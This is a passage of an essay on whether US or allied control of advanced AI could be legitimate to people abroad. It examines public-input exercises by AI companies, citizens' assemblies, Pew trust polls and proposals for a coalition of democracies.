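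OpenAI's sample included Kenyans, but everyone had to read English, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. The 80% figure is also less reassuring than it seems. Participants ranked answers OpenAI had generated to prompts it had chosen, without reading the Model Spec, and an AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Disagreement was greatest over political speech, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories, subjects on which countries differ sharply.

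Anthropic's 2023 exercise drew all its participants from the United States. Huang and colleagues say this was partly because several team members lived there and knew the country. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. In a poorer country, the same screen might exclude most of the people AI was about to affect without their knowledge.

Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275. They used software to sort the voters into two groups by opinion, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that everybody in the first group and half of the second supported would score only 0.5, even if the first group was much larger. The researchers kept statements that scored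 above about 0.72, a cut-off they chose so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

This protects minorities well when there are two groups, but the world might have ten. A statement with 90% support in each of ten groups would score only 0.35 and fail. A global version would need a different cut-off or formula, and whoever picked it would greatly influence the result.

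The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as a comparison model and less biased on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It does not show that the model followed the public's wishes, because the researchers had no direct measure of that.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that a system should follow the wishes of the people it affects, which means all of humanity if it affects everybody. By that standard, an American public was the wrong group to consult about a chatbot with users around the world. But they do not say how to combine billions of conflicting wishes, which is most of the difficulty.

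Other early exercises had less effect than their scale suggested. In 2023, OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants for its "democratic inputs" grants to test ways of consulting the public, according to Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI on the grants. She thinks the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. In 2022, Meta consulted nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. It then held two smaller forums on generative AI, including one with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

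In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and some outside experts, but not from the public. Anthropic did ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but the survey included only people who already use Claude, and answering it did not amount to helping write the constitution.

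### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving decisions to mini-publics, small groups chosen by lottery, would bypass the people they are supposed to represent. The members think like the population when they are chosen, but after weeks of study and debate many have changed their minds, as intended, and the group no longer thinks like the population.

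Suppose 60% of the world's people favour a training run, and so do 60% of an assembly's members when they arrive. After hearing two months of evidence, only 30% of the members still do. If their vote is binding, the other 8.2 billion people have to accept a decision that most of them oppose, made on evidence they have not heard by people they cannot vote out. Lafont calls this blind deference. She thinks assemblies can still help by challenging majority opinion and starting a public debate, as long as the public makes the final decision.

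Ireland used a citizens' assembly in the way she recommends. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens drawn by lot recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Politicians then put the question to a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. The assembly influenced the outcome without bypassing politicians or voters. But Kenyans have no referendum on American AI, so they could not vote on the recommendations of an assembly that spoke for them.

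This difference also weakens the objection. Lafont compares an assembly with citizens who govern themselves, but on American AI, Kenyans already have to defer blindly to officials whose rules are secret, so an assembly would take no power away from them. Americans would have more reason to complain, since an assembly in which they held 4 of 100 seats could overrule the Congress they elected if its votes were binding. Kenyans could also complain if a company used an assembly's approval as an excuse to ignore Kenya's parliament.

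Defenders also point out that a lottery treats people equally, because everyone has the same chance of a seat. But that chance is tiny: if an assembly of 1,000 replaced all its members every year, a person eligible for 60 years would have about a 1 in 137,000 chance of ever serving. Nearly everyone would be represented only by strangers who resembled them.

Landemore wants to reach far more people. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of users, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. Participants in a large online deliberation would then revise the draft. National assemblies, with referendums where possible, would follow over several years and lead to a global assembly that could approve or replace the text. This would partly answer Lafont's objection, because much of the public would have taken part before the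 global assembly decided.

The early stages would depend heavily on the companies whose power is in question. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of 25 leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Such models might distort what people told them. She wants people in the later stages to check and correct the models' work. The users who answered might also be unrepresentative of humanity. She replies that the first democratic constitutions left out women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is too optimistic, since women already lived in those countries and could strike, march and refuse to pay taxes. Kenyans would have no comparable leverage over an AGI project, and in scenario C they might have none at all.

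### Who chooses the question

In the company exercises of 2023 to 2025, participants discussed how models should behave, such as whether a chatbot should be neutral and whether an agent should ask before spending money. Nobody asked them whether to train a more powerful model, who should have access to it, or how to share the profits, though these are the decisions in which people abroad have the most at stake. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power.

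A company can reasonably reply that it has to start somewhere, and that ordinary people can judge a chatbot's answers more easily than a training plan. But citizens don't need to know how to train a model to have a view on what risk of disaster is acceptable. Juries similarly decide cases that depend on DNA evidence after hearing from experts.

The better remedy is to let the members choose their own question. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens drawn by lot has chosen the subjects of citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. A similar council for AGI could have put access on the agenda in June 2026, whatever Anthropic or the White House preferred.

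Funding also matters, because a company that pays for an assembly can stop paying. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, give another reason for independence. They think AI companies and governments would prefer to slow down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. To trust one another, they need inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Not all sides would believe an inspector who works for a company and judges it by the company's own standards. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. It could report what it saw, although it would depend on inspectors for the facts.

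### Advice that nobody has to follow

A government can still ignore an independent assembly with a good question. In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". He rejected three of its 149 proposals immediately, and the government later weakened or dropped many others.

Landemore accepts that a global constitution for AI would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Foreigners could use such a constitution to shame a company or a government. But the declaration took decades to become influential, and an intelligence explosion might be over in months.

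*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, raises a different worry about Claude's constitution, which ranks Anthropic above every other party whose instructions the model follows. The more complete such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open to public argument. A constitution written with public input could have the same effect if the company kept the final say, because the company could then claim that the public had already been consulted.

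Campaigners have mostly tried to connect assemblies to institutions that already exist. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes "docking points" in the UN's meetings on AI, where officials would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberations. Governments would have to do very little, so they might agree to it. But the UN bodies have no power over American laboratories, so a Kenyan assembly member would be heard by officials who cannot grant what she asks for.

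Connecting an assembly to the people who make the decisions would be more useful. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits on emergency powers in advance and review afterwards whether officials had kept to them. This suits AI well, because 1,000 people cannot deliberate in the few days before an urgent order. They could decide beforehand, for example, that no emergency justifies cutting off a hospital without notice unless the notice itself would be dangerous. After an order like the one in June 2026, they could question the officials responsible and publish a judgement. The United States would have to agree to answer them, and the present administration almost certainly would not.

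Allied governments could give a global assembly some power without waiting for Washington. In MacAskill's design, four of the eight founding allies can block a major decision that needs the founders' agreement. If four allies promised in advance to vote against any release that the assembly had rejected, people in Kenya and Brazil would have a share in a veto. This would combine a mini-public with Rubenstein's surrogate accountability, but it would have the weakness of all surrogates, because Kenyans could not hold Canada to its promise if Canadian voters turned against it.

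## What people outside the United States say about trusting it with AI

Pollsters can question far more people than a citizens' assembly can, and they have asked tens of thousands of people abroad whether they trust the United States with AI. The answers are some evidence of perceived legitimacy, but they vary widely between countries, and the polls asked much narrower questions than whether the United States should control AGI.

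### Pew's surveys of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent survey is by the Pew Research Center, which questioned more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Lippert (2026) presented the results in September in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. (The median is the middle percentage when the countries are ranked.) China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

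The Chinese state broadcaster was pleased with this result. But CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) also mentions that it covers only 12 countries and regions, which leaves out most of the 37 countries surveyed. Even in the typical middle-income country, fewer than half of people trusted China.

A year earlier, the order was reversed. In *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) described a Pew survey of 25 countries, conducted in early 2025, that included 28,333 adults outside the United States. Pew asked how much people trusted each power to regulate the use of AI effectively, and counted "a lot" or "some" as trust.

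| Power | Trusted it, 2025 (median of 25 countries) | Did not trust it, 2025 | Trusted it, 2026 (median of 7 middle-income countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different sets of countries, so the table can't show that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year or that trust in the EU fell sharply. Nine of the 25 countries in 2025 were EU members, and 16 were rich. None of the five places where China came first in 2026 was on the earlier list. Since 37 minus 25 is 12, Pew may have asked the question in 2026 only in places it had missed the year before, in which case the two sets don't overlap.

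In four poorer countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia), more people already trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it in 2025. Part of the change may still be real, because Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, said favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year. Pew would have to repeat the question in the same countries to find out how much of the change is real.

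### Which countries trusted the United States

In 2025, at least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center. So did half or more in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. People in 14 other countries, including most of the European countries surveyed, broadly distrusted the United States to do so.

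Most Kenyans trusted the United States with AI, most trusted the EU, and more trusted China than did not. If Pew had asked which of the three should have the final say over AI in Kenya, respondents could have picked only one, and many might have picked none. Their answers look more like general goodwill than a choice of who should be in charge.

Opinions about America explain a lot of the variation in trust within countries. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left. Feelings about AI also matter. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned.

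There was also little American AI regulation to judge at the time, since Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Most respondents probably knew almost nothing about the subject and answered from their general impression of the United States. Their answers still have some value, because a general impression of a country is a reasonable guide to how it will behave. But because the figures depend on that impression, they could change quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

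### Why a median is not a share of humanity

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that "48% of people" had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI. Pew had found that 48% was the median across the countries it surveyed, which can be very different from the percentage of all people in those countries who hold that view.

Suppose a pollster surveys five countries, one with a billion people and four with 25 million each. The shares of people who trust the United States are 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 65%. The median is 35% whichever country has which figure, but the share of the five countries' combined population that trusts the United States depends almost entirely on the largest country's figure.

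| Invented case | Trust in the large country | Trust in the four small countries | Median | Share of all 1.1 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country trusts most | 65% | 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% | 35% | 62% |
| Large country trusts least | 20% | 30%, 35%, 40%, 65% | 35% | 22% |

The real survey was closer to the first case. India has about 45% of the people in the 24 foreign countries that Pew covered in 2025, and the eight countries that trusted the United States most on this question have about two thirds. If 60% of people trusted it in the top four countries, 50% did in the next four, and nobody did anywhere else, 39% of people across the 24 countries would have trusted it, which is more than the median of 37%. If a quarter of people in the other 16 countries also trusted it, the share would be about 47%.

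So the median made the United States look less trusted than it was among the people in those countries. However, the survey left out China. If 10% of Chinese people trusted the United States to regulate AI (an invented figure), adding China's 1.4 billion people would bring the share back down to about 36%. The survey also left out Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people. The 25 countries it covered have well under half of the world's population, so nobody can work out from these surveys what share of humanity trusts the United States with AI.

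Whether to weight the results by population depends on the question. A median treats countries equally, much as the UN General Assembly does, so in the 2026 results Sri Lanka counts as much as Pakistan, which has more than ten times as many people. That is useful for estimating how many governments might face voters hostile to an American AGI. If each person has a claim to a say, the number of people matters more.

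### American models and the American government

People may distrust a country's government but like its companies' products. In June 2026 Public First, a London consultancy, published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Nigeria, India and Vietnam, but not China (GZERO Media, 2026).

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries surveyed, including Canada, Britain and France, thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. But when Public First asked whose models people trusted, they ranked their own country's first and Japan's second, with American models just behind. Many people strongly trusted Chinese models, while many others strongly distrusted them.

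Japan ranks high even though no Japanese company makes one of the leading models. Respondents were probably rating Japan itself rather than its AI, just as Turks in Pew's survey seem to have been rating America.

Outside the United States, 19% of people said they did not trust an American model, while a median of 48% did not trust the United States to regulate AI in 2025. The two figures come from different questions in different countries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that American companies' products worry fewer people abroad than the American government does. Distrust of the American government also doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries.

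Most of the people who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This suggests that they get something out of the products. It doesn't show that they accept American control in practice, though a defender of that control could read it that way, whatever they tell pollsters. A commuter who distrusts the only bus company in town may still take the bus without wanting the company to run the town. In scenario B, where countries depend on American AI, we would expect heavy use whether or not people accept American control.

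More than three quarters of respondents also said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. Similarly, people in Pew's 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. These findings help statists, who think that each people should govern AI for itself, more than they help campaigners for a world parliament. Many people abroad may care more about controlling AI in their own country than about having a vote on what happens in San Francisco.

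### Trust that depends on the president

Pew's other 2026 surveys found negative views of the United States. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman 2026), which covered 36 countries in June, reported that ratings of the United States had fallen, fewer people called it a reliable partner, and concern about its foreign policy and the health of its democracy had grown. In middle-income countries, most people said that it interferes in other countries' affairs.

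Only 23% (probably another median) had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, according to *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* (Razdan, 2026). About two thirds had little or no confidence in him. In July, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reported that more people had confidence in the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, than in Trump. People still saw the United States more positively than China in only six countries, according to *China and Xi are seen more favourably than the US and Trump* (CNA, 2026).

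The change from Trump to Biden in 2021 offers a clue to how much of this is about Trump and how much is about the United States. In the 12 countries Pew surveyed in both 2020 and 2021, median confidence in the American president rose from 17% to 75%, and the median share with a favourable view of the United States rose from 34% to 62%. Congress, the courts and the Constitution had changed little. The country's rating rose about half as much as the president's, so foreigners do distinguish between the two, but not very sharply.

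People reasonably trust a government less when they distrust its leader, but this is a problem for American control of AGI no matter who is president. A population that was happy to leave AGI to Biden might have been horrified to leave it to Trump four years later, and the reverse is true of some voters on the European right. If the United States held a decisive advantage for decades, people abroad would have to trust many presidents they had no part in choosing.

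The surveys were also too early to reflect the events of 2026 that matter most. Pew conducted all of its interviews before Australians learned of the Medicare breach, and most or perhaps all of them before the June order against Anthropic. Trust may have fallen since, although many people in Lagos or Madrid may never have heard of either.

### Americans have doubts too

In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%). People in India, Nigeria, Israel and Kenya trusted American regulation more than Americans did.

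Americans look even more sceptical in other polls. The Next Web reported that in 2026, 67% told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. The 67% is 20 points above the previous year's figure for distrust, but most of that gap probably comes from asking about "confidence" instead of "trust", because 62% had already told Pew in 2024 that they had little or no confidence in the government. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, an article on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed and well below the average of 54%.

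Many Americans don't share their president's aim of global dominance in AI, either. In a survey in late June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

Foreigners' distrust is in some ways ordinary, since people everywhere complain about governments and Americans complain about theirs more than most. But unlike Americans, Spaniards who distrust the US government cannot act on their doubts at the next US election.

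### What nobody asked

Pew asked about regulating AI, and respondents could have understood "regulate" in different ways. A Kenyan might have thought of whether the American government can make OpenAI act responsibly, which almost anyone would agree is that government's job. She could trust it to do that and still object to its deciding which models Kenyan hospitals may use. Distrust is ambiguous too. One Australian may fear that the United States will leave its AI companies alone, while another fears that it will order them to cut Australia off. Both would give Pew the same answer, but the first wants more American control over AI companies and the second wants less.

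The word "effectively" also makes the question about results, so it is closer to output legitimacy than to whether people abroad should have a say.

Regulating a technology is also a much smaller power than controlling AGI. In scenario C, the United States could do something like disarm another country's air force. People in many countries trust American regulators to judge whether a new aeroplane is safe, but that is very weak evidence that they would let the United States do that.

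A pollster could describe an AI project powerful enough to overrule every government and ask who should decide what it does. The options might include the United States alone, the United States with its allies, a body that represents all countries, and nobody, because the project should not go ahead. The wording could affect the results. Ghassim and Pauli's respondents, for example, liked a world government much better when the question described it as democratic, and "the United States, with independent inspections" could easily attract far more support than "the United States". Most respondents would also be considering the matter for the first time, so polling them before and after several days of discussion would be more informative than asking them once over the phone.

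### From trust to legitimacy

Suppose such a poll found that 70% of Kenyans would trust the United States to control AGI. This would be good evidence that Kenyans see American control as legitimate, but it would not amount to consent. A patient who trusts her surgeon completely can still refuse an operation, so the surgeon also needs her permission. That permission means something only if she could have refused and the surgeon would then have stopped. The poll would not give Kenyans that power, because nobody proposes to call off an American AGI project if they say they oppose it.

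A poll also gives the other 30% no reason to go along with the majority. When a party loses an election in Kenya, its voters have had their say and can try again in five years, but people who disagree with a poll's result haven't lost a contest they agreed to enter.

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the British political theorist David Beetham criticised social scientists who followed Max Weber in treating power as legitimate when people believe that it is. He argued that legitimacy depends on whether people could justify the power by their own beliefs and values, which an observer can investigate without simply counting who approves. For example, a devout Indonesian might trust the United States because she assumes that its AGI would respect her religion. If it didn't, her trust would rest on a mistake, and American officials couldn't use it to justify their power over her.

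Trust is worth even less if the trusted power produces it. Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it comes from the power they are supposed to be judging. Polls in North Korea would be a clear example. If billions of people came to rely on an American AGI for news, schooling and advice, a poll showing great trust in the United States might be measuring what the AGI had taught them. This is a reason to take the surveys of 2025 and 2026 more seriously than any conducted after AGI exists.

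Trust can still lead to real consent if an institution turns it into a decision. Kenya's parliament could vote to let an American project handle certain dangers on Kenya's behalf, for ten years and on conditions that an outside tribunal would enforce. Members of parliament would find that vote much easier to defend in a country where most people trust the United States. The project would then have some input legitimacy in Kenya, because Kenyans would have authorised it through their elected representatives and could later refuse to renew the arrangement. In scenario C that refusal might have no effect, so parliament would need to secure its conditions earlier.

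Neither trust nor distrust can prove whether American control would be legitimate. The large gap in trust between left and right in Australia suggests that some people's distrust has more to do with party politics than with anything the United States has done with AI. People can also wrongly distrust a power that treats them well.

But widespread distrust weakens two of the arguments for American control. Kagan thought most of the world's people benefited from American predominance. If many of them doubt this, his defenders need to explain why Americans can judge those people's interests better than the people themselves can. Aschenbrenner's plan requires other governments to give up their own superintelligence projects in return for American promises, and an elected government would struggle to persuade voters to accept that bargain if they don't consider the United States a reliable partner.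 It would be more likely to start a rival project, turn to China, or withhold chipmaking equipment, which could make the race more dangerous for everyone.

Distrustful countries will also want firmer guarantees. A government whose voters trust Washington might settle for regular consultation, while one whose voters don't might insist on a veto, a kill switch or its own copy of the model. Accepting less doesn't mean that the trusting country has a weaker claim. An American who trusts her president still has a vote, partly because she may change her mind, and a Kenyan who trusted the United States in 2025 may need a say for the same reason.

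## Whether allied participation makes the project legitimate for everyone else

MacAskill's plan would give eight allied governments a vote on AGI. About 420 million more people would then have a government inside the project, but another 7.4 billion would still have none. Supporters of a coalition think these outsiders would benefit too, because a coalition represents more people than the United States alone, allies could stop Washington from abusing its power, allied citizens want much the same things as outsiders, and more countries could join later. A Kenyan could accept all of this and still question whether Germany and Japan have the right to decide for her.

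### Eight orders of magnitude, then one

Forethought's argument that widening a coalition adds little moral diversity relies on counting people in factors of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight factors of ten, and going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

This argument is less favourable to a coalition when applied to actual populations. V-Dem estimates that 28% of the world's people live in the countries the table counts as democracies.

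| Who has representation | People | Share of the world | Orders of magnitude above one ruler | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | Almost none | 0 | |
| The United States | 340 million | 4% | 8.53 | 8.53 |
| The United States and eight allies | 760 million | 9% | 8.88 | 0.35 |
| All democracies | 2.3 billion | 28% | 9.36 | 0.48 |
| Everyone | 8.2 billion | 100% | 9.91 | 0.55 |

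Adding the eight allies increases the number of people represented by 0.35 of an order of magnitude, about a third of the 1.03 gained by then adding everyone else. If adding the rest of humanity is too small a gain to matter much, adding the allies matters even less. Someone who counts this way should hardly care whether Germans have a vote, as long as the United States stays democratic. Forethought's better reason for including allies is that the United States might stop being democratic. That is an argument about restraint and doesn't depend on how many people the project represents.

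A logarithmic scale makes sense when each addition matters less than the one before, and moral diversity may work like that. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models it by imagining rare "bodhisattvas", who have the right values and would devote most of their resources to them. Most other people care little about distant galaxies, so even one bodhisattva with power could put a lot of the universe to good use. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a ruling group of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one. A group of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a group of a million would almost certainly include dozens.

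The model puts the best number of powerholders somewhere between 10,000 and a million, after which extra people add little. The United States has 340 million people, so the model gives almost no reason to bring in allies, let alone Kenyans. It also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as two people picked at random from the whole world, but citizens of nine rich democracies differ less than that. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, and its author thinks including it would favour a wider distribution.

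Legitimacy should be measured by a plain count of who has a vote, not on a logarithmic scale, because a person's claim to a say doesn't shrink when a billion others already have one. On Forethought's scale, replacing a dictator with a junta of eleven generals would gain 1.04 orders of magnitude, slightly more than giving a voice to all 7.4 billion people outside the coalition. By the plain count, bringing in the allies would cut the share of the world's people without a vote from 96% to 91%. Even that overstates the improvement, since the allies could never outvote Washington on an ordinary decision.

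### What allies would stop

If allies made an autocratic takeover less likely, as MacAskill and Hadshar expect, outsiders would be safer too, because a dictator with AGI would threaten everyone. But a policy can hurt outsiders even if no leader wants to be a dictator.

Under MacAskill's rule for major decisions, the United States would need the support of five of its eight allies. If it wanted to seize the project and each ally had a 20% chance of agreeing, it would get that support about 1% of the time. Now suppose it wanted to reserve scarce computing power for hospitals in member countries. This would please voters in every member country, so each allied government might have an 80% chance of agreeing, and the policy would pass about 94% of the time. Both calculations treat the allies' choices as independent, which they wouldn't be. Still, a voting rule can be very good at preventing a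 coup but almost useless for stopping a policy that all the members like.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a real-world test of the voting rule, because governments had to take sides. The Bush administration counted Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among its supporters, while Canada, Germany and New Zealand stayed out. These eight countries are MacAskill's founding allies, and Washington would have needed the support of five. A binding vote might have made some of the five supporters more cautious, since several offered little more than political support. But the rule would not obviously have protected Iraqis, who would have had no vote.

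### Where allies' interests part from outsiders'

Allied citizens share many of the outsiders' interests. A catastrophe caused by AGI would kill Germans and Kenyans alike, so a German minister who insisted on safety tests would protect both. Germans and Kenyans also lost access to Anthropic's strongest models on the same day in June 2026. An ally with a seat in the project might demand notice before the next cut-off.

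An ally could ask for notice for its own citizens only, and would then have less reason to argue on Kenya's behalf. Joining the project could also give an ally much more profit to protect. Suppose an American project earned $1 trillion a year and Washington gave a tenth of it to everyone abroad. A German and a Kenyan would each get about $13. Under MacAskill's division of the shares, the average Kenyan would get slightly less, about $11, but the average allied citizen would get $357 and the average American $1,529, before subtracting what their governments had invested. As an allied citizen, the German would no longer share the Kenyan's complaint and would have a good deal to lose if Kenya got more.

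Forethought's draft treaty also lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members, but not for non-members in good standing.

The choice of members also doesn't reflect what their people have at stake. MacAskill and Hadshar list the countries they think likely to take part because they lead in AI (the United States), are its close security allies, or are essential to making chips. These criteria are sensible for making the project work, but a country that makes no chips could be left out even if AGI might wipe out most of its jobs. Existing AI diplomacy is similarly skewed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Britain, South Korea and France led recent high-level meetings and finds "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership", meaning leadership from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live.

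MacAskill concedes in a footnote that his plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the best that the United States would accept. That gives allies a reason to settle for the plan, but people in countries outside the project would get no vote in return for accepting it.

### More power and fewer rivals

A coalition could also leave outsiders with less protection than they would have under a purely American project. Forethought observes that other countries would find it harder to force a coalition to share its models. The coalition would have more military and economic power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential adversaries.

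Forethought mentions this while explaining how a project could become a world government. For a Kenyan, it is a serious drawback. At present, the Netherlands can refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips, and it might use that threat to get better terms for everyone. Once it joins the project, it probably won't. Kenya then loses a possible counterweight and faces a project that is harder to resist.

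On Pettit's account, people are dominated when they are subject to power they do not control. A slave therefore does not become freer when her master takes on eight partners. She may be better off if the partners quarrel or if one of them is kind, but she controls none of them. The best case for the coalition on this view is that nine governments find it hard to agree to do something terrible. How much protection that gives outsiders depends on how often the governments would agree anyway.

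Amodei would deliberately put pressure on countries outside his coalition of democracies by making it "less and less attractive" to stay out. This may work, and some countries would be glad to join. But if a government joins to avoid economic ruin, its membership is poor evidence that its people accept the terms.

### Ryan's reply to Amodei

Amodei published his essay on 11 June 2026, and the order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's models came the next day (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The order made no exception for citizens of the democracies he hoped to unite.

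A day later, Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, criticized the international half of the essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, but objects that Amodei keeps comparing AI to nuclear weapons while forgetting what governments did about them. Governments formed alliances, but they also created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which included rivals as well as friends.

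Ryan thinks a closed coalition would struggle to inspect the places where the dangers are, which may be in countries it distrusts. It would also struggle to get other governments to comply, because governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He adds that developing countries appear in the essay only once, as recipients of benefits that members might choose to hand out, although their weak health systems and poor cyber defences make them especially vulnerable. A coalition that claims authority because its members are democracies also undermines that claim when it shuts people out of making the rules.

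Ryan acknowledges that biological research is hard to inspect, and that in 2001 the United States pulled out of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons after a decade of work. His answer is to start designing inspections earlier. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI, the most exposed countries to have a central part in setting standards, and negotiators to learn from decades of arms control. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

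The nuclear precedent is less equal than Ryan suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Ryan is also a little hard on Amodei, who hopes the whole world will eventually join, though Amodei sets no date and gives no country a right to join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* similarly criticizes democracies for walling themselves off.

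Ryan argues largely from effectiveness. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) does too, suggesting that the strongest argument for wide participation may be that AI rules won't work without it. Washington would accept this argument more readily than one about rights, but it helps the wrong countries most. The coalition needs China's cooperation because China could ignore its rules and build a dangerous model, but it can do without Kenya's because Kenya couldn't build one. MacAskill similarly wants non-members to benefit, "especially ones that could potentially steal model weights", though he adds that sharing is also fairer. Kenya's inability to threaten the coalition doesn't weaken its citizens' claim to a say.

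### What happened to the trade club

The world trade system shows that a club can grow and that growth may not be enough to make it legitimate. *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (Keohane, 2002) includes a study by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye of what they call the "club model". From 1944, ministers from a fairly small number of mostly rich countries met in secret to make rules on one subject at a time. Trade ministers ran the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and finance ministers ran the International Monetary Fund. The ministers then presented their parliaments and publics with finished deals.

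Keohane and Nye judge the model very successful at getting governments to cooperate. Secrecy let ministers strike bargains that lobbyists couldn't easily undo, and trade became much freer. But this success also made outsiders care more about the rules. Developing countries resented following rules that rich countries had written, though they wanted to join the club and have more power inside it rather than destroy it.

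Most countries eventually joined the world trade system, but membership did not guarantee them a part in its negotiations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 countries in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members. After the organisation's 1999 meeting in Seattle, India's commerce minister complained that only about 30 countries had taken part in the real consultations, while more than 100 were left out and some could not even enter the premises. Cabrera (2007) found that the organisation still worked mainly on the club model, despite some steps towards openness.

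Trade ministers at least needed developing countries to agree to new rules, which gave those countries some bargaining power. An AGI coalition would not need Kenya's agreement to train its next model, so it could stay small for much longer.

Looser AI groups have already opened up to outside countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 47 parties had signed up to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, by 2024, and that nine of them were not members. The Council of Europe let six non-member countries, including Costa Rica and Peru, help draft its AI convention. But members lose nothing when another country adopts their principles, whereas they would lose something by sharing votes and profits.

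*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts Western AI clubs, which expect members to share democratic values, with the organisation China is promoting, which tries to attract a much wider group by offering access and development while asking for little agreement on values. An African government that Washington's coalition turned away could join China's organisation instead. That might push the coalition to admit more countries, at least in scenario A, where China is a real alternative.

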